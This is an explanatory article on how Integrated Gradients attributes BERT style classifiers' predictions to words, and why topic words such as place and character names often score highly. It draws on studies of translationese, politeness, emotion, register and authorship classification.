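# Topic words, style and Integrated Gradients in fine-tuned BERT classifiers

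## What do Integrated Gradients measure in a BERT classifier, and what counts as style?

Integrated Gradients (IG) explains a neural network's output by giving each part of the input an attribution score, a number for its contribution to that output. For text, researchers usually show the scores as colour, with brighter words contributing more to the prediction. They often apply IG to classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, a language model from Google. Some of these classifiers predict something about how a text is written, such as its author, its politeness, or whether it is a translation. In these cases, the bright words are often names and topic words.

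In *Explaining Translationese*, Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022) trained a BERT classifier to tell German originals from German translations of Spanish, using paragraphs from the European Parliament. The twenty tokens with the highest average Integrated Gradients scores for "translation" included "nicaragua", "colombia" and "bilbao". Over the whole test set, "bilbao" averaged 0.53 and the verb "entstand" ("came into being") averaged 0.70. A translator's habits may show in tense, word order or punctuation, but they hardly explain why a speech mentions Bilbao.

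### From a sentence to a probability

BERT-family models (BERT, RoBERTa, multilingual BERT) are Transformer encoders that have learned from large amounts of text to fill in masked words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the tokens in each text and trained BERT to recover them from the words on both sides. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on labelled examples of one task.

The fine-tuned classifier's tokenizer first cuts the sentence about Bilbao into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The multilingual model in the translation study also lowercases the text and removes umlaut marks. A word outside the vocabulary becomes several tokens, and a double hash marks each piece that continues a word. For example, "##wald", a common ending of German place names, was among the top tokens for originals. The tokenizer also adds [CLS], a token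 that doesn't represent any word, before the sentence and a separator after it.

Each token then becomes an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the base-size model, which is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position and one for the text segment it belongs to. The embeddings pass through twelve layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information from all positions into the vector at every position, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "bilbao" also holds information about its neighbours, and vice versa. Researchers who want scores for single words therefore usually compute them at the embeddings, before the mixing starts.

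The classifier's last part reads one vector only, the final one at the [CLS] position. Call it $C$. With $K$ labels, fine-tuning adds a matrix $W$ of $K$ rows and 768 columns, and the product $CW^T$ gives one number per label, the logit. (Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues' model has one more small layer in between.) The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

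With two labels, the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

Information at the other positions affects the prediction only if it reaches $C$. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), this makes [CLS] a poor bottleneck, because its vector discards useful information held in other tokens and intermediate layers. Devlin and colleagues note that $C$ is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning makes it one by adjusting all the model's parameters, including the embeddings, to make the correct label more probable. Because the labels are the only guidance, this training rewards any pattern that separates translations from originals, whether or not a linguist would call it a feature of translation.

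### Style, topic and shortcuts

Style is how a text is written, to the extent that this can vary while the subject stays the same. Topic is what the text is about, including the people, places and events it names. *Style or Content?* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes style classification in nearly these words, and *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) also distinguishes what a text conveys from how it conveys it. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2023) gives an example in which one writer writes "We could not find the right care-giver for her" and another reports the same news as "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament."

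The traditional evidence of style is the function word, a common grammatical word such as "the", "of" or "but". Function words are frequent in texts on any subject, so even a short sample gives a usable count. *Detecting multiple authorship of United States Supreme Court legal decisions* (2011) repeats the classic argument that an author should use "with" at the same rate in cooking recipes as in news about oil futures. Mosteller and Wallace chose 70 function words for their study of the Federalist Papers in the 1960s. There is still no agreed list, according to *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026), and many researchers use the 100 or 200 most frequent words in their corpus. In an experiment that Wang reports, eight Dutch students each wrote nine texts on fixed topics, and counts of 60 function words identified the right author out of two in 81.5% of cases. With 50 function words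 and eight punctuation marks, the figure was 88.1%.

Syntax, the way words combine into phrases and clauses, is the other traditional place to look for style. *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) explains that researchers turned to it because word counts alone do badly on very short texts, across genres, and when the true author may not be among the candidates. A writer's preference for long subordinate clauses should persist when the subject changes, but the results are mixed. Wang cites a comparison on poetry in which a word-based classifier fell to 56% while models of sentence structure reached 78 to 87%. On news, the same two approaches were about equal. In another study, a model of sentence structure scored 24% across topics, compared with 70% for a model of character sequences.

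Function words can also vary with topic. In newspaper articles by two Greek authors who each wrote about both culture and politics, Mikros and Argiri (2007) found that four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with the topic. When they kept only 22 measures that seemed neutral, the accuracy of a topic classifier dropped from 79.5% to 49%, which is chance, while that of an author classifier dropped only from 96% to 93%. In that small corpus, at least, much of the style remained after the topic was removed. Whether this holds in general is unsettled, and Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, still treat the separation of style from content as an open question.

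The border is disputed in several places:

- An author's favourite subjects help to identify the author. Someone who reviews only action films is easy to recognise by the vocabulary of action films, but a classifier that has learned this link may be useless on the same person's posts about anything else. By the definition above, favourite subjects are topic.
- Choice among synonyms involves content words and is nevertheless style. "Attendant" and "care-giver" can name the same person.
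- Politeness formulas such as "could you please" are style as well, since the request is the same without them. They also have a compact form that a highlight can pick out.
- Emotion words are the hardest case. Researchers on text style transfer, the automatic rewriting of a text in another style, often count sentiment as a style, which *Text Style Transfer* (2020) treats as arguable. Anyone who changes "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a film review has changed the opinion too.

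The later overview *Text Style Transfer* (2024) notes that some work on style transfer goes further and assumes that each token carries either style or content, never both. If that were true, one could sort the highlighted tokens into two groups and count them. Troiano and colleagues consider many styles too complex and nuanced for this, and the synonyms alone make the assumption doubtful.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the researcher wants learned. In *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, a sequel to the translation study, Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) call reliance on such cues "Clever Hans" behaviour, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its questioner. In the parliamentary data, the translated paragraphs tend to mention Spanish places and the originals German ones, so a place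 name predicts the label without being a feature of translated language. An ordinary test on held-out texts does not expose a classifier that depends on this association. The classifier still scores well because the held-out texts come from the same collection and, as Liu and colleagues point out, preserve the same association between content and label.

### The Integrated Gradients formula

In a linear model, each input's contribution is its value multiplied by its coefficient. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, and the closest equivalent is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. But the gradient only describes the network's behaviour near the current input, and the output often levels off once the evidence is strong. All gradients are then close to zero, even though the input contains strong evidence.

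Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, got round this by collecting gradients along a whole path instead of at its end. Their formula for one input number $x_i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output to explain, such as the probability or the logit of "translation". The input $x$ consists of the concatenated embeddings of all tokens, which is 61,440 numbers for a paragraph of 80 tokens, the average length in the translation study. The baseline $x'$ is an input of the same size that stands for missing information. Sundararajan and colleagues used zeros for text, while Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues used the embedding of the filler token [PAD], and the choice can change the scores. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves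 in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope of $F$ with respect to $x_i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the change in $x_i$ from the baseline to the input. Their product is the part of the total change in $F$ that the formula assigns to $x_i$.

This yields 768 scores for each token. To get one, researchers add them up:

$$A_t = \sum_{d=1}^{768} \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x)$$

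A positive sum counts towards the label and a negative sum against it. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues averaged over the dimensions instead, which divides every sum by 768 and doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms, properties that any attribution ought to have. *Sensitivity* demands that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a score other than zero. Plain gradients break this rule wherever the output has levelled off. *Implementation invariance* demands equal scores for two networks that give equal outputs on every input, however differently their builders wired them. Two rival methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, break this one, because they replace gradients with finite differences, for which the chain rule of calculus does not hold in general.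 *Completeness* demands that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness implies sensitivity. It also justifies summing over embedding dimensions, because the token scores $A_t$ still add up to exactly the difference between the classifier's output for the text and its output for the baseline.

### A worked example

A function of two inputs is enough to show the gain. Let $t$ be the strength of a topic cue and $s$ that of a style cue, and let

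$$F(t,s) = \min(1,\ t+s)$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 between the two points. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper that introduced DeepLIFT, used a small network with this behaviour to show how other methods fail. At the input, $t+s$ is 2, well past the ceiling of 1, so a slight change in either cue does nothing and the plain gradient is 0 for both. Deleting one cue at a time is no better: $F(0,1)$ and $F(1,0)$ are both still 1. By either method, neither cue matters.

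IG follows the line $(\alpha,\alpha)$, on which $t+s = 2\alpha$. Up to $\alpha = 0.5$ the output is still climbing and both slopes are 1. From there on it is flat and both slopes are 0. Hence

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = 1\times\int_0^{0.5} 1\,d\alpha = 0.5$$

and the same for $s$. The two scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

Software can't solve the integral exactly for a real network, so it uses an average over $m$ points on the line instead. With $m = 5$, the example gives 0.4 for each cue and 0.8 in total, which is 0.2 short of the correct total. A gap like this is a sign that $m$ is too small, and with 101 points the total rises to 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking for this gap routinely. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

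A small change to the function shows that an IG score does not predict the effect of deleting a word. Let the topic cue count double, so that $F(t,s) = \min(1,\ 2t+s)$. The output now reaches its ceiling at $\alpha = 1/3$, and IG gives two thirds to topic and one third to style. Yet deleting the topic word would not change the output, because $F(0,1)$ is also 1. An IG score measures a word's share of the change in output between the baseline and the input.

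Integrated Gradients is still appealing because it works on any network that has gradients, requires no change to the network and takes a few lines of code. The sum of the attributions also provides a check that most explanations lack. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish a faulty model from a faulty attribution method, or either from the effects of the unnatural inputs that such tests create. The axioms were attractive because they seemed to settle at least whether the method was at fault.

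The axioms behind Integrated Gradients (IG) do not settle every question about attribution, as its inventors acknowledge. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and the input $(1,3)$, IG credits the whole output to $x_1$, whereas another method that satisfies many of the same axioms splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented IG, call the choice between the two somewhat subjective. They also left open the question of interactions between input features. Shrikumar and colleagues accepted that IG solves the problem of outputs levelling off but warned that it could still give "highly misleading results".

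### Faithful and plausible explanations

One of the first uses of IG on text was on a network that classified questions by the type of answer they called for. IG marked the name "charles" as a trigger for yes/no questions, and Sundararajan and colleagues interpreted this as an undesirable correlation that the network had learned. They may well have been right, but the inference holds only if the scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computes.

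In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations, which match how the model works, from plausible ones, which convince people. Neither property guarantees the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

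In a style classifier, a heatmap that highlights "the" and "of" might seem right to a student of style yet misrepresent what the classifier uses, while one that highlights "Bilbao" might look wrong but accurately show that the classifier has learned the wrong thing. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and may vary with the model, the task and even the individual input, so a method's success on film reviews does not establish that it is faithful on authorship. They note that all such heatmaps assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. There is particular reason to doubt this assumption for style, because word rates and word order are properties of several words together.

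A bright topic word in a style classifier therefore has three possible explanations.

**The classifier uses topic.** The place name pushes the prediction towards "translation" because it reliably occurred with that label in the training data. The highlight accurately shows what the model relies on, so the problem is in what the model learned.

**IG overstates the word.** The classifier may use the name a little or hardly at all, and the error is in IG, which gives the name too large a score because of the baseline, the path or the shape of the function.

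The classifier may rely on stylistic features such as the rate of function words, the order of clauses or the length of sentences, none of which is contained in a single token. Suppose that in an 80-token paragraph, a city name accounts for 0.2 of the output and style accounts for the other 0.8, spread evenly over the remaining 79 tokens. Each of those tokens gets a score of about 0.01. The city name then scores about twenty times as high as any other token, even though every score is correct and the prediction depends mostly on style.

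All three can be true of the same picture. For example, a classifier might take a tenth of its evidence from place names, IG might show that share as a fifth, and the rest of the evidence might be spread too thinly across the text to be visible.

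## Which words are highlighted when a classifier is trained on style labels?

Topic words also get high IG scores in classifiers of emotion, text type and authorship, so the pattern seen with place names in the translation classifier is not limited to parliamentary debates. But IG highlights other words too. The most detailed evidence comes from *Does BERT Learn as Humans Perceive?* (Hayati, Kang and Ungar, 2021), which compares IG scores with the words that people highlighted in the same texts.

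### The Hummingbird comparison

Hayati and colleagues fine-tuned BERT classifiers for eight styles: politeness, sentiment, offensiveness, anger, disgust, fear, joy and sadness. They used four public datasets: requests from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia labelled for politeness, film reviews labelled for sentiment, and two sets of tweets, one labelled for offensiveness and one for emotion. They then picked 500 texts from held-out parts of the datasets, using the classifiers' scores to find strong examples of each style.

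Hayati and colleagues hired 622 people in the United States through the platform Prolific. Three of them judged each text for each style, and those who saw the style in the text highlighted the words that gave them that impression. A word's human score is the average of the three judgements, where 1 means a cue for the style, −1 a cue against it and 0 neither. They named the dataset Hummingbird. They computed BERT's word scores with layer IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that computes scores at a chosen layer of the network, and used a baseline of zeros.

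The two sets of scores were only loosely related. Joy and sentiment were among the closest matches, with correlations of 0.288 and 0.273 over all words in the vocabulary. Even at 0.288, one set of scores accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. For offensiveness, the correlation was 0.088 over all words but 0.224 over frequent words, so some of the mismatch is probably noise from words that occur only once or twice. The scores could also differ in sign. In one sentence that both people and the classifier judged polite, people highlighted "understand", "like" and "accept", but IG scored only "accept" as evidence of politeness and the other two as evidence of impoliteness.

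The following words had high scores from both sides, or from one side only:

| Style | People and BERT | People only | BERT only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | lovely, delightful, loving, smart, trouble | hilarious, thank, moved, good, clear | disappointed, scenes, suffers, hi, optimism |
| Positive sentiment | delightful, lovely, smart, solid, excited | deep, thanks, fun, deftly, best | shocking, scare, move, absolutely, wow |
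| Joy | excited, love, entertaining, great, perfect | moved, share, performances, congrats, smile | movies, managing, referring, documentary, baseball |

Hayati and colleagues conclude that BERT gives more weight to content words than people do. Only four of the fifteen words in the last column are clearly topic words ("movies", "documentary", "baseball" and "scenes"), though the longer list for disgust adds "business", "church" and "exam". Among the others, "disappointed", "shocking" and "wow" express a reaction, and "hi" could plausibly go with polite requests. People also highlighted a content word, "performances", as a sign of joy. The last two columns show the words on which people and BERT differed most, so they can't be used to judge how common topic words are among high-scoring words in general.

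Some of the odd words may also be highlighted because the texts differ from the classifier's training data. The politeness classifier was trained on requests from websites, but the 500 texts include film reviews, which are the likely source of "scenes" and "suffers". A high score for "scenes" may therefore reflect how the classifier behaves on unfamiliar text more than any link it has learned between films and politeness.

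Hayati and colleagues also checked whether the highlighted words predict the labels. They built a simple classifier from each ranking that assigns a style to any text containing at least one of the top words. The human lists did better for most styles, although they came from only 500 texts. BERT's lists did better on impoliteness, negative sentiment and fear. For impoliteness and negative sentiment, this is likely because people consistently marked swear words, which are rare in the original politeness and sentiment data. For fear, topic words such as "facebook" and "theatre" appeared in the test texts and helped. Topic words therefore carried some information about the fear label that a classifier could use, but the test does not show that BERT used it, because the word-list classifier is a separate program.

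The human highlights are not a very reliable standard either. At least two of the three workers agreed on the label of a text 73.2% of the time, but on individual words only 27.7% of the time, ranging from 20.0% for fear to 33.5% for sentiment. Hayati and colleagues write that they consider BERT and people different, and do not consider BERT wrong or people always reliable.

Most of the eight labels also may not be styles, because they concern sentiment or emotion. Hummingbird's most relevant results are therefore those for politeness, but BERT's politeness classifier was its weakest. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 69.4 out of 100, compared with 98.0 for offensiveness.

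### Highlights that survive retraining

Topic words could be an accident of one training run. To rule this out, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions*, trained the same kind of classifier 100 times, each time on a different random split of the data. The classifier used XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, to sort web pages into eight registers, such as narrative, how-to and interactive discussion. In each run, the researchers took the 20 words with the highest IG scores from each correctly classified page, then kept only words that appeared in more than 60% of the runs and in more than five pages.

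The surviving words are a mixture of style and topic words. For how-to pages they include "how", "tips", "recipe" and "ingredients", and for discussions "question", "answer" and "forum". For narrative pages they include the news agency "reuters" as well as "bundesliga", "nba" and "kardashians". The names of the two sports leagues came up in all 100 runs, so chance in training does not explain them, although a systematic error in IG would also have recurred in every run. Register is also harder to separate from topic than politeness is. A recipe, for example, gives instructions and is about food.

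Rönnqvist and colleagues ranked words by their average score, which places a rare word with a large effect above a common word with a small one. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) measured attention, the weights with which a Transformer mixes information between tokens, in models that identify the author or genre of literary texts. Rare and unusual words had the highest average attention, but the most frequent words ranked high when attention was summed over all their occurrences. So a list of top words by average score can consist largely of names even if common words contribute more in total.

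### Disagreement with people is not an attribution error

If the classifier has learned to treat "baseball" as a sign of joy, a faithful attribution must highlight the word, and it will then agree less with human highlights. The Hummingbird correlations measure plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often quantify plausibility by how closely attributions resemble human highlights.

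Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human labels of any kind to test faithfulness, partly because an explanation should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. When a classifier labels a rude request as polite, the words that make it sound rude to people are unlikely to have caused the error. An attribution that highlighted them would look sensible but wouldn't explain the prediction.

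Agreement with human highlights also depends on the model, even when the attribution method stays the same. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found that fine-tuning large language models for a classification task brought gradient-based highlights considerably closer to human ones. A low correlation can come from a model that uses different words than people do, an attribution method that misrepresents the model, or people who do not report everything that influenced them.

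There is some evidence for the last possibility. In *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles from Eye Tracking, Annotations*, de Langis and Kang (2022) tracked the eye movements of 20 readers on 90 Hummingbird texts. They announced a style for each block of ten texts, such as polite tweets, but included two texts of another style. They expected surprise to make readers look longer at the words that convey the unexpected style. As a control, other readers saw the same texts in blocks where they matched the announced style.

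Readers looked for a long time at names, usernames and film titles. In "Thank you for your kind comment", the Hummingbird workers had highlighted only "thank you", while the readers looked mainly at "your kind comment". These results suggest that the highlights people make on request don't fully capture how they read, although a long look at a name does not prove that the name affected anyone's impression of politeness.

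The same experiment shows how little the available measures have in common. For IG, the human highlights and the eye movements, de Langis and Kang marked the parts of the texts that scored above the median. The parts that all three measures selected made up only 5 to 6% of everything that at least one of them selected. Three random selections of half the text would overlap by about 14%, so the three measures showed no common core at all. (The comparison cannot say anything about function words on their own, because de Langis and Kang joined each one to the nearest content word.)

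No better standard has replaced human highlights since then. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), all existing tests of faithfulness are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary with the task and the model.

### Training on human highlights

If people's highlights mark the words that ought to matter, one could train a classifier to use them. Hayati, Park and colleagues (2022), in *StyLEx*, tried this with the Hummingbird data. StyLEx is a BERT classifier with an additional layer that predicts, for each token, how strongly people would highlight it. The model appends this prediction to the token's vector and takes the largest value of each number across all tokens. The final layer classifies the text from the result. Training minimises two errors at once:

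$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$ is the error on the text's label, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}}$ is the error on the highlights, and $\alpha$ was 0.05. Because Hummingbird's 500 texts are too few to train the final model on, Hayati and colleagues first used them to train a model that predicts highlights. They used this model to add artificial highlights to the much larger original collections, then trained the final model on both.

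They tested StyLEx on texts from the original sources and on texts from elsewhere: Enron emails for politeness, Amazon product reviews for sentiment, other tweets for offensiveness and Reddit comments for the emotions. The table gives BERT's F1 scores, averaged over five runs, and the number of points that StyLEx gained or lost against them:

| Style | BERT, original source | Change with StyLEx | BERT, new source | Change with StyLEx |
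|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 67.96 | −2.12 | 71.45 | +2.73 |
| Sentiment | 96.52 | +0.07 | 86.70 | +0.29 |
| Offensiveness | 97.75 | +0.06 | 88.62 | +0.38 |
| Anger | 89.04 | −0.03 | 77.49 | +0.02 |
| Disgust | 86.50 | +0.40 | 74.06 | +0.57 |
| Fear | 95.66 | −0.03 | 78.42 | +0.06 |
| Joy | 88.02 | +0.10 | 75.20 | −0.94 |
| Sadness | 88.38 | +0.03 | 78.37 | +0.34 |

Hayati and colleagues write that StyLEx beat BERT on new sources for every style, but the score for joy fell by almost a point, and only politeness improved noticeably, by 2.7 points. They attribute this improvement to the many spurious content words in the original politeness data, which would fit the idea that human highlights steer a classifier away from topic. The gain did not carry over when they built StyLEx on RoBERTa, XLNet or T5 instead of BERT; politeness scores on the Enron emails got worse by 1.6 to 2.8 points.

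StyLEx changed the explanations far more than the accuracy. Its word scores had an average correlation of 0.44 with human highlights on held-out Hummingbird texts, compared with 0.039 for IG on an ordinary BERT classifier. Human judges found StyLEx's highlights easier to understand in 72.5% of comparisons. These results are not very surprising, because StyLEx's scores come from a layer trained to imitate human highlights, whereas IG is designed to trace the classifier's decision.

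The design does not guarantee that the decision depends on the highlighted words either. The final layer receives the highlight predictions as one or two numbers alongside 768 others, and can give them little weight. StyLEx may therefore highlight "thank" and still classify by "scenes". Testing this would require applying the same attribution method to both models, or deleting words and checking whether the predictions change.

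Hayati and colleagues ran a test that they interpret as evidence of faithfulness. They kept only the top-scoring words of each text, up to 30% of the average text length, and trained a new BERT classifier on them. On joy, the new classifier reached an F1 score of 83.16 with StyLEx's words and 45.54 with IG's. On politeness, the scores were 63.08 and 43.92. The result shows that a model can learn the label from the words StyLEx picks, but not which words the original classifier used, because the test trains a new one.

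Later work on training with human highlights has had mixed results. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) pushed the attention weights in a model's last layer towards the words that people had marked. One of their tasks was to recognise sentences that contain an argument, on which classifiers tend to overfit to the vocabulary of particular debates. BERT's F1 score rose by 14% on debates absent from training but by only 1% on familiar ones, as one would expect if the highlights had made it depend less on topic. ModernBERT, a newer encoder, improved by about 1% on familiar debates, though not consistently, and two models that process text only from left to right did not benefit. BERT improved on six of the 14 versions of their tasks.

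### Character names in fan fiction

Authorship is a better test case than joy or sentiment, because a character's name is weak evidence of how an author writes. In *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups*, Brad, Manolache and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT to decide whether the same person wrote two texts. The texts were fan fiction, which amateurs write about characters from existing books, films and games. They came from PAN, an annual series of competitions in authorship analysis. The work that supplies the characters is called the fandom.

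Brad and colleagues suspected that the usual division into training and test data made the task too easy, so they divided the stories in five ways. The overall score is the average of four standard measures, on a scale up to 100:

| Split | Test authors in training data | Test fandoms in training data | BERT's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | at least one per pair | yes | 95.6 |
| Clopen | mostly | mostly | 97.4 |
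| Open Unseen Authors | hardly any | most | 90.2 |
| Open Unseen Fandoms | some | none | 91.6 |
| Open All | none | none | 88.7 |

They then applied IG to two of these models, one from the Closed split and one from Open Unseen Fandoms, and compared the highlights on the same excerpts. The most important words in the Closed model were names such as "serena" and "russell", but these names mattered less in the Open Unseen Fandoms model. Brad and colleagues explain that a model is less likely to rely on names that were not in its training data.

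This interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence is four short excerpts, with no count of how much of the total score fell on names. The two models also differ in training set size as well as fandoms, with about 134,000 pairs for the Open Unseen Fandoms model and 248,000 for the Closed model. A model that does not rely on unfamiliar names may still rely on names just as much in stories from the fandoms in its training data. One excerpt has characters called Anger, Disgust and Sadness, and a list of top words could not distinguish these names from emotion vocabulary.

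Names could also be useful to these models for another reason. In the large PAN dataset, only pairs of stories by different authors ever share a fandom, so if both texts mention Serena, they very probably have different authors. In the Closed split, about 9% of the training pairs share a fandom, and all are labelled "different authors". A model can apply the rule that a shared name suggests different authors even to characters that do not appear in its training data, so separating the fandoms of the training and test data does not make the rule useless.

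Retraining provides stronger evidence. Brad and colleagues used software to find the named entities in the smaller version of the Open All data and replace each with its type, so "Wolverine" became "person". BERT's overall score rose from 81.7 to 83.1. Most of the gain came from a better ranking of the pairs, while the F1 score stayed at 73.5. The overall score of a character-based version of BERT rose from 71.0 to 73.6, but two of its four measures fell.

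The difference was larger on DarkReddit, a set of 1,026 examples that Brad and colleagues collected from a Reddit forum about the darknet. They tested the fan-fiction models on it without further training. The model trained on the original stories scored 67.0, the one trained on stories without names scored 72.6, and all four measures improved. Forum posts about drugs and anonymity rarely mention characters from fan fiction, so what the first model had learned about names was of little use there. Brad and colleagues report one figure per setting and no spread over repeated trainings, so the 1.4-point gain on fan fiction is less certain than the 5.6-point gain on DarkReddit.

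These numbers support the suspicion, raised by the highlights, that BERT relies on names at the expense of more reliable signs of authorship. They do not confirm that the highlights are accurate, because the better score comes from a different, retrained model. That score does not show what share of the first model's decisions depended on names, or whether IG estimated that share correctly.

Texts from different fandoms can also share a topic. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, found a split that treated "Star Wars" in the training data and "Star Wars: The Clone Wars" in the test data as different topics. They selected 70 fandoms with as little overlap as possible and compared several methods on this selection and on random ones. One method, deliberately based on topic, masks the most frequent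 words and compares the rest. Its overall score was 0.874 on the random selections and 0.852 on the careful one, while a method based on short sequences of characters stayed at about 0.93. Even 0.852 is high for a method that uses almost only content words. Some overlap in topic may remain, but authors also choose different content words for the same thing, such as "attendant" and "care-giver".

A more direct check is to give a model only the topic. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) describes such a test with Opus 5.5, a large language model from Anthropic, on 34 recent papers in computational linguistics. Given five topic keywords and asked who works on the subject, the model named one of the paper's authors for four papers (12%). It did better with the full text, so it must have used something beyond the keywords, but that could have been the extra detail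 about the topic rather than the style.

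## Why does a fine-tuned BERT model learn topic when its labels concern style?

Topic can reduce the loss, the error that fine-tuning minimises, just as much as style can. For a single text, the usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A model that gives each of two equally common labels a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. Suppose that 90% of the paragraphs that mention Bilbao are translations. A model that gives "translation" a probability of 90% whenever the name occurs has an average loss of only 0.33 on these paragraphs. An equally reliable phrase typical of translators would lower the loss by the same amount, so the labels alone do not lead the model to use the phrase rather than the name.

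Learning a topic cue early can also slow the learning of style. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct label's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that label, so training changes the model less as $p$ rises. The gradient is 0.5 when the model gives two labels equal probability, but only 0.05 once place names alone have raised $p$ to 0.95. Any stylistic cue in the same text then gets a tenth of the original training signal.

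Topic and style cues can be about equally useful to a classifier. In *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation*, Gero, Kedzie and colleagues (2019) trained simple classifiers on words and three-word sequences to distinguish sentences from gothic novels, philosophy books and pulp science fiction. With only proper nouns masked, the classifier was right 86% of the time. A classifier given only nouns, verbs and adjectives scored 80%, and one given everything except those words scored 75%. Random guessing would score 33%. Most sentences therefore contain enough evidence of either kind to classify them, and we can't tell from the 86% score which kind the full classifier used.

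Much newer models can also often identify authors from subject matter. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that Opus 5.5 could rarely name one of a paper's authors from keywords, but did so in 53% of cases from the title and abstract and in 76% from the full text. An abstract also contains some of its authors' style, so style may account for some of the 53%.

### Bible translations with a controlled overlap in content

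Ordinary test sets preserve the link between topic and label, so Liu and colleagues controlled the strength of this link in an experiment published in June 2026. They used English translations of the Bible, which express the same content in different words. They cut each translation into passages of five consecutive verses and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to recognise which translation a passage came from. In the simplest version, the model had to distinguish the American Standard Version from the Darby translation. They excluded near-copies of other translations and translations with obvious peculiarities, such as very simplified language.

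Their measure of shared content is the overlap

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

where $C$ is the identity of the passage and $S$ is the label, in this case the translation. The entropy $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the label before one knows anything about the text. The mutual information $I(C;S)$ is the amount by which knowing the passage reduces this uncertainty. At $\alpha = 0$ the passage gives the label away completely, and at $\alpha = 1$ it gives no information about the label.

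For example, suppose each of two translations supplies ten passages. Four passages appear in both translations, and the other six in each translation appear only there. This makes 20 texts with two equally common labels, so $H(S)$ is 1 bit. For the eight texts from shared passages, knowing the passage leaves the full bit of uncertainty. For the other twelve it leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is

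$$H(S \mid C) = \frac{8}{20}\times 1 + \frac{12}{20}\times 0 = 0.4$$

The mutual information is therefore $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ bits, and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the proportion of each translation's passages that also appear in the other. With $k$ translations, $H(S)$ and $H(S \mid C)$ are both multiplied by $\log_2 k$, which cancels out, so $\alpha$ has the same meaning for any number of translations.

Liu and colleagues trained classifiers at six levels of overlap, with the same number of texts each time, and tested every classifier at all six levels. The table gives the accuracy for two translations in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

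| Overlap in training | Tested at the same overlap | Tested with no shared content | Tested with fully shared content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 55.3 |
| 0.2 | 94.7 | 88.5 | 65.4 |
| 0.4 | 91.5 | 84.2 | 75.5 |
| 0.6 | 89.5 | 84.8 | 81.8 |
| 0.8 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| 1.0 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 86.7 |

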